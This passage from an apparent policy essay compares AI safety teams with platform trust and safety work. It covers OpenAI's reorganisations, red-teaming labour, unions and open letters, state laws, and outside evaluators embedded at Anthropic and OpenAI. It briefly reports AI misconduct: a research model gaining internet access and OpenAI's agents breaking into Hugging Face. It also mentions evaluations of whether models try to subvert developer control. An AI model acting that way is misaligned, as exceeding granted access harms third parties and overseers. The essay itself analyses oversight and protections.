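Besides the lack of layoffs, OpenAI's defenders can point to its safety measures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company describes how it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

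OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published that September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's safety tests. A rough equivalent in trust and safety is Zoom's 90-day freeze on new features in 2020, which also came after something had gone wrong.

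Whether all this answers the critics depends on what they think AI companies are losing. It could be safety staff, their independence from the people who want to launch products, or their power to delay a release. A company can reduce one of these without reducing the others.

Twitter lost about 30% of its trust and safety staff in seven months, according to Australia's regulator. The regulator's figures do not cover independence, but the staff probably had little to lose, since a new owner could order company-wide cuts within days. We do not know how much power they had to delay a launch before or after the takeover. They lost some influence along with their jobs, if Jeff Allen is right that the employees Twitter had just laid off might have negotiated a better outcome with Turkey's government.

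Mission Alignment is almost the reverse case. OpenAI moved all seven employees to other teams, and as far as the reporting shows, none left the company. They did lose independence, because they had worked under their own leader and now answer to other teams' managers. They probably did not lose power to delay a release, since nothing in the published description of the team suggests they had any. Headcount alone would therefore miss the loss of independence, and a list of closed teams could suggest that OpenAI had removed a check on its launches when it probably had not.

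The reorganisations of July 2026 are more serious because they involved people who assess models before release. Again, there are no reported job losses. Chen and the critics disagree about independence, and both have a point. A safety researcher who joins a project early can influence more decisions, but may find it harder to tell the project's boss that the finished model should not ship.

Under OpenAI's written rules, its safety staff could not block a release even before the merger. In the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must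 also have safeguards in place during development. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, for its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards this required.

The shelved launch is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. It shows that a failed test can stop a release, which is more than the critics' account suggests. It doesn't show who made the decision, or whether the leadership would have accepted the same advice if the results had been ambiguous and a rival had been about to launch.

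Citron and Waldman's worry about compliance work may also apply to AI safety teams. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI says that its internal practices still go beyond what the law requires. If the paperwork grew while those extra practices declined, AI safety would have followed trust and safety quite closely, even without layoffs.

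### Where the two kinds of work differ

Some safety research makes the product better. Heidecke's work at OpenAI included model alignment and reward systems, which shape how a model responds, and customers will pay for a model that reliably does what they ask. Platform staff found it much harder to show commercial value, since measures against harm could also reduce engagement. But commercial value protects only part of AI safety work. A team that looks for reasons not to release a model struggles to prove its worth, as fraud and hate-speech teams do, because its successes are disasters that did not happen. We might therefore expect companies to keep alignment work that helps the current model and neglect research on distant risks, which fits Leike's complaint about Superalignment.

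AI safety researchers are also scarce, and rival companies want to hire them. Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems before Heidecke, went on to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. This demand gives researchers bargaining power that contract moderators lack, and probably helps explain why they speak out more than the trust and safety leaders whose silence Casey Newton criticised. Hitzig and Robinson each resigned in 2026 and published their reasons, and Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. But Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed when their leaders left, so researchers' freedom to leave may protect their careers more than their work.

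The timing of the work differs too. Moderators mostly deal with posts that users have already made, whereas AI companies run many of their tests before release, when a bad result can still stop the launch. There is some overlap, though, since trust and safety staff review new features in advance and AI companies monitor for misuse after release. Testing before release helps only if the company will wait for the results, which Robinson doubted.

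### Red-teaming

Red-teaming for harmful content is the part of AI safety work that most resembles trust and safety. Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies could repeat two mistakes from content moderation by relying on contract workers with little protection and ignoring how the material affects them. They argue by analogy, taking their evidence of psychological harm from research on moderators, and call for studies of red-teamers because so little is known about the work.

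Pendse and colleagues, in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), add a reason why red-teaming might harm people in its own way. A red-teamer has to play the attacker, thinking up cruel or criminal requests and pressing until the model complies. The paper compares this work with that of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, and adapts those professions' protections for their members. This argument also relies on parallels, so it cannot show how many red-teamers become ill or whether the borrowed protections would work for them.

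The interviews in *Organization Matters* are direct evidence that some red-teamers suffer in much the same way as moderators have, but they cannot show how common this is. A survey that measured symptoms among red-teamers, moderators and other technology workers would test that better.

Automation could spare people some of this, since one model can attack another thousands of times without anyone reading most of the output. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argue for combining automated tools with human expertise, and they are concerned about how automation affects workers' skills and control over the job. Their paper is also an argument rather than a measurement. The fear that companies will use automation mainly to save money comes from moderation, where TikTok and Meta have cut staff as they handed more decisions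 to AI. Payroll and contract records would show whether AI companies are doing the same to red-teamers. If they are, contract workers will probably be the first to go, and a count of safety employees would not show their departure.

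## What could protect AI safety work

In the United States a company can usually close, merge or move a safety team without asking anyone outside. Four things might make that harder, or at least easier to see: a stronger profession, collective action by staff, legal duties, and outsiders who work inside the company.

### Shared expertise and a professional body

Vykhrest thinks AI companies could save years by borrowing from trust and safety, and draws five lessons from the platforms' mistakes:

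- Safety is a social problem as well as a technical one. Child development experts, for example, should help design a chatbot for minors, not just test it at the end.
- Companies should build safety in from the start, because adding it later costs more and works less well.
- They should disclose their failures before a leak does it for them, as happened with Meta's policy of letting chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.
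- Some harms will surprise everyone, so companies need monitoring and a plan for responding.
- The people most likely to be hurt should help design the safeguards, and companies should pay them for it.

Vykhrest's case for bringing the two communities together is mostly about time. Platforms hosted Islamic State propaganda for years before they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to share what they knew. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. She gives no figures for her claim that late fixes are "exponentially costlier", but the forum's late start does show how slowly rival companies can learn to cooperate.

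AI companies could copy the forum's method. A member computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a terrorist video and adds it to a shared database. Other members compare new uploads with the database and catch copies without exchanging the video. An AI company can check its training images the same way and remove known child abuse material without making staff look at every file, though the check misses anything that nobody has hashed yet. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used a similar check on LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, and found more than a thousand such images.

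Expertise like this makes safety staff more useful, but not harder to fire. Trust and safety staff had learned most of these lessons by 2022, and many lost their jobs anyway.

A professional association can do little about that. TSPA does not license practitioners or bargain with employers, but it can show dismissed members job openings and keep them in touch with colleagues. This helps the members, but the employer still decides whether the job exists. The public also benefits somewhat, because a company that later regrets its cuts can find experienced people rather than improvise as Zoom did in 2020.

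AI safety staff don't seem to have an equivalent association. They can take courses and earn certificates in AI governance, but they don't need one to test a frontier model. The closest thing to a professional standard is AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a non-profit, will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under. The standard doesn't cover a company's own risk assessors.

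A licence would offer stronger protection. If the law let only licensed assessors approve a model, a company could not get around one assessor's refusal by having a product manager approve it instead. But a licensing body has to know what competent practice is, and AI safety researchers still disagree about that. Licensing rules written today might also exclude the sociologists and child-protection experts Vykhrest wants on the teams.

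### Unions and open letters

A union contract can make some of an employer's promises enforceable. It might require the company to have good cause to dismiss anyone, and let an arbitrator reinstate a worker fired without it. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to show an arbitrator its evidence against the three safety staff it fired in October 2026.

Trust and safety workers have occasionally tried collective action. In July 2025, staff at TikTok's Berlin office went on strike with the union ver.di over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. The union wanted severance pay and a longer notice period, which would have helped the workers but would not have kept the team in place.

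US law requires employers to bargain with unions over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to launch. It also gives supervisors no right to union representation, and in a small safety team the supervisor may be the person whose judgement most needs protecting. AI researchers can also leave for a rival company, so they may see less need for a union than moderators do.

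An open letter is quicker to organise. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

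The letter addressed a problem no single employer can solve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all gain by cooperating but each fear being the only one to cooperate. A union at OpenAI could not bind Google, and a licence would govern individuals rather than how fast the industry moves. People at rival companies, including executives, can sign a letter to show that they want the same thing.

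An open letter cannot protect the people who sign it. It gives them no right to see evidence, appeal a dismissal or refuse a task. "Pacing the Frontier" also did not put many of its signers at odds with their bosses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that supported developing such tools.

In another letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Their position was closer to that of a safety team in conflict with its managers. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take on work that Anthropic had refused to do with looser limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Facebook's staff put similar pressure on Mark Zuckerberg in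 2020, and many of them later lost their jobs.

### What the state laws require

Legal duties apply whether or not staff are organised or brave. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

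SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Companies may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection covers employees, so it appears to exclude contract red-teamers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin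 in 2028.

None of these duties requires a company to have a safety team or to disclose how many people work on safety, but California requires the framework to cover internal governance. A company that names its safety team there might have to publicly explain any later decision to dissolve it, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the team out. Australia's eSafety Commissioner got Twitter's staffing figures by asking for them in a legal notice. US states could ask AI companies for their safety staffing figures every year at little cost.

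Citron and Waldman worry that legal duties lead companies to produce paperwork instead of doing real safety work. Vykhrest similarly distinguishes risk management from minimum compliance, which she sums up as "What's the least we can do to avoid liability?" It is too early to test this on the new state laws, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much like the documents those laws call for. It included a section on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from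 future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

An official who checked only that the report existed and covered the right topics would have missed the disagreement. METR found it because its staff had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. But METR could hardly have disputed whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold if the company had never written one down. So paperwork can support judgement if someone with enough access and expertise reads it. Whistleblower protection and audits help with that more than a duty to publish does. The Illinois audits will be the better test, and much will depend on whether auditors question staff or only read documents.

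### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator comes from an outside body and works inside the company with access similar to that of staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the final model also learn little about whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, or how managers respond to a warning.

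On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work under these terms. The six evaluators have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues, and has compared the evaluators to the resident examiners that regulators place in big banks.

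OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots. The interpretability company Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in more detail. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four months of work on whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

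| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models and records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models; selected tests and records |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
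| Other terms of publication | No company veto | Staff conversations usable only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish the point independently | No results on internal-only models |

All three evaluators may tell the public about redactions that affect their work. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

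Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot doesn't provide it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge.

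Redaction has already limited what an outside assessor could publish about Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories of redaction it announced that October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss.

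A committee of British MPs then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He pointed out that commercial secrecy is no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

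AI companies let evaluators in by choice, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, that the company could revoke any authority METR has. The terms announced since then do not let evaluators stay against the company's wishes, and OpenAI's pilots end within months unless it agrees to more. Companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also had a "silent exit option". Evaluators that want to be invited back therefore have a reason to be tactful in their criticism.

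Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Twitter's case suggests that legal power matters more than good relations. X Corp. answered eSafety's notice badly, but it had to answer, and the public saw the figures.

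### A reorganisation as a test

Suppose a company moves its dozen catastrophic-risk assessors from an independent head of safety to the executive in charge of products. They all keep their jobs and pay. The executive wants to launch a model this quarter, but the assessors want another month to investigate a worrying test result.

A professional association would probably hear about the move from its members, but could do nothing about it. If the association had a respected code of practice, an assessor could at least cite it when refusing to sign off the test. A union might have negotiated advance notice of the reorganisation. It could also defend an assessor whom the executive punished for insisting on the extra month, but it could not delay the launch. An open letter could publicise the dispute, though a dozen people are much easier to identify and blame than eleven hundred.

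In California, the company would have to publish the change and the reasons for it if its framework gave the head of safety a role in approving models and the move took that role away. If the framework said only that "qualified staff" assess the risks, the company would probably not have to publish anything. An assessor who believed the model was seriously dangerous could report it with legal protection, but an argument over one more month of testing might not meet that standard. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might learn of the pressure by interviewing the assessors.

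Embedded evaluators are the most likely to notice a problem with the assessors' reporting line early. METR's team at Anthropic would be working alongside the assessors and might be able to publish what it saw, since a reporting line doesn't obviously fit any of the redaction categories Anthropic has given as examples. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff might hear of the same problem from a pre-approved employee, but they could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it or they could establish it some other way. Neither group could delay the model. To make a delay possible, the company would need a rule that someone outside the product division must approve each launch, and that the product executive cannot overrule or replace that person.
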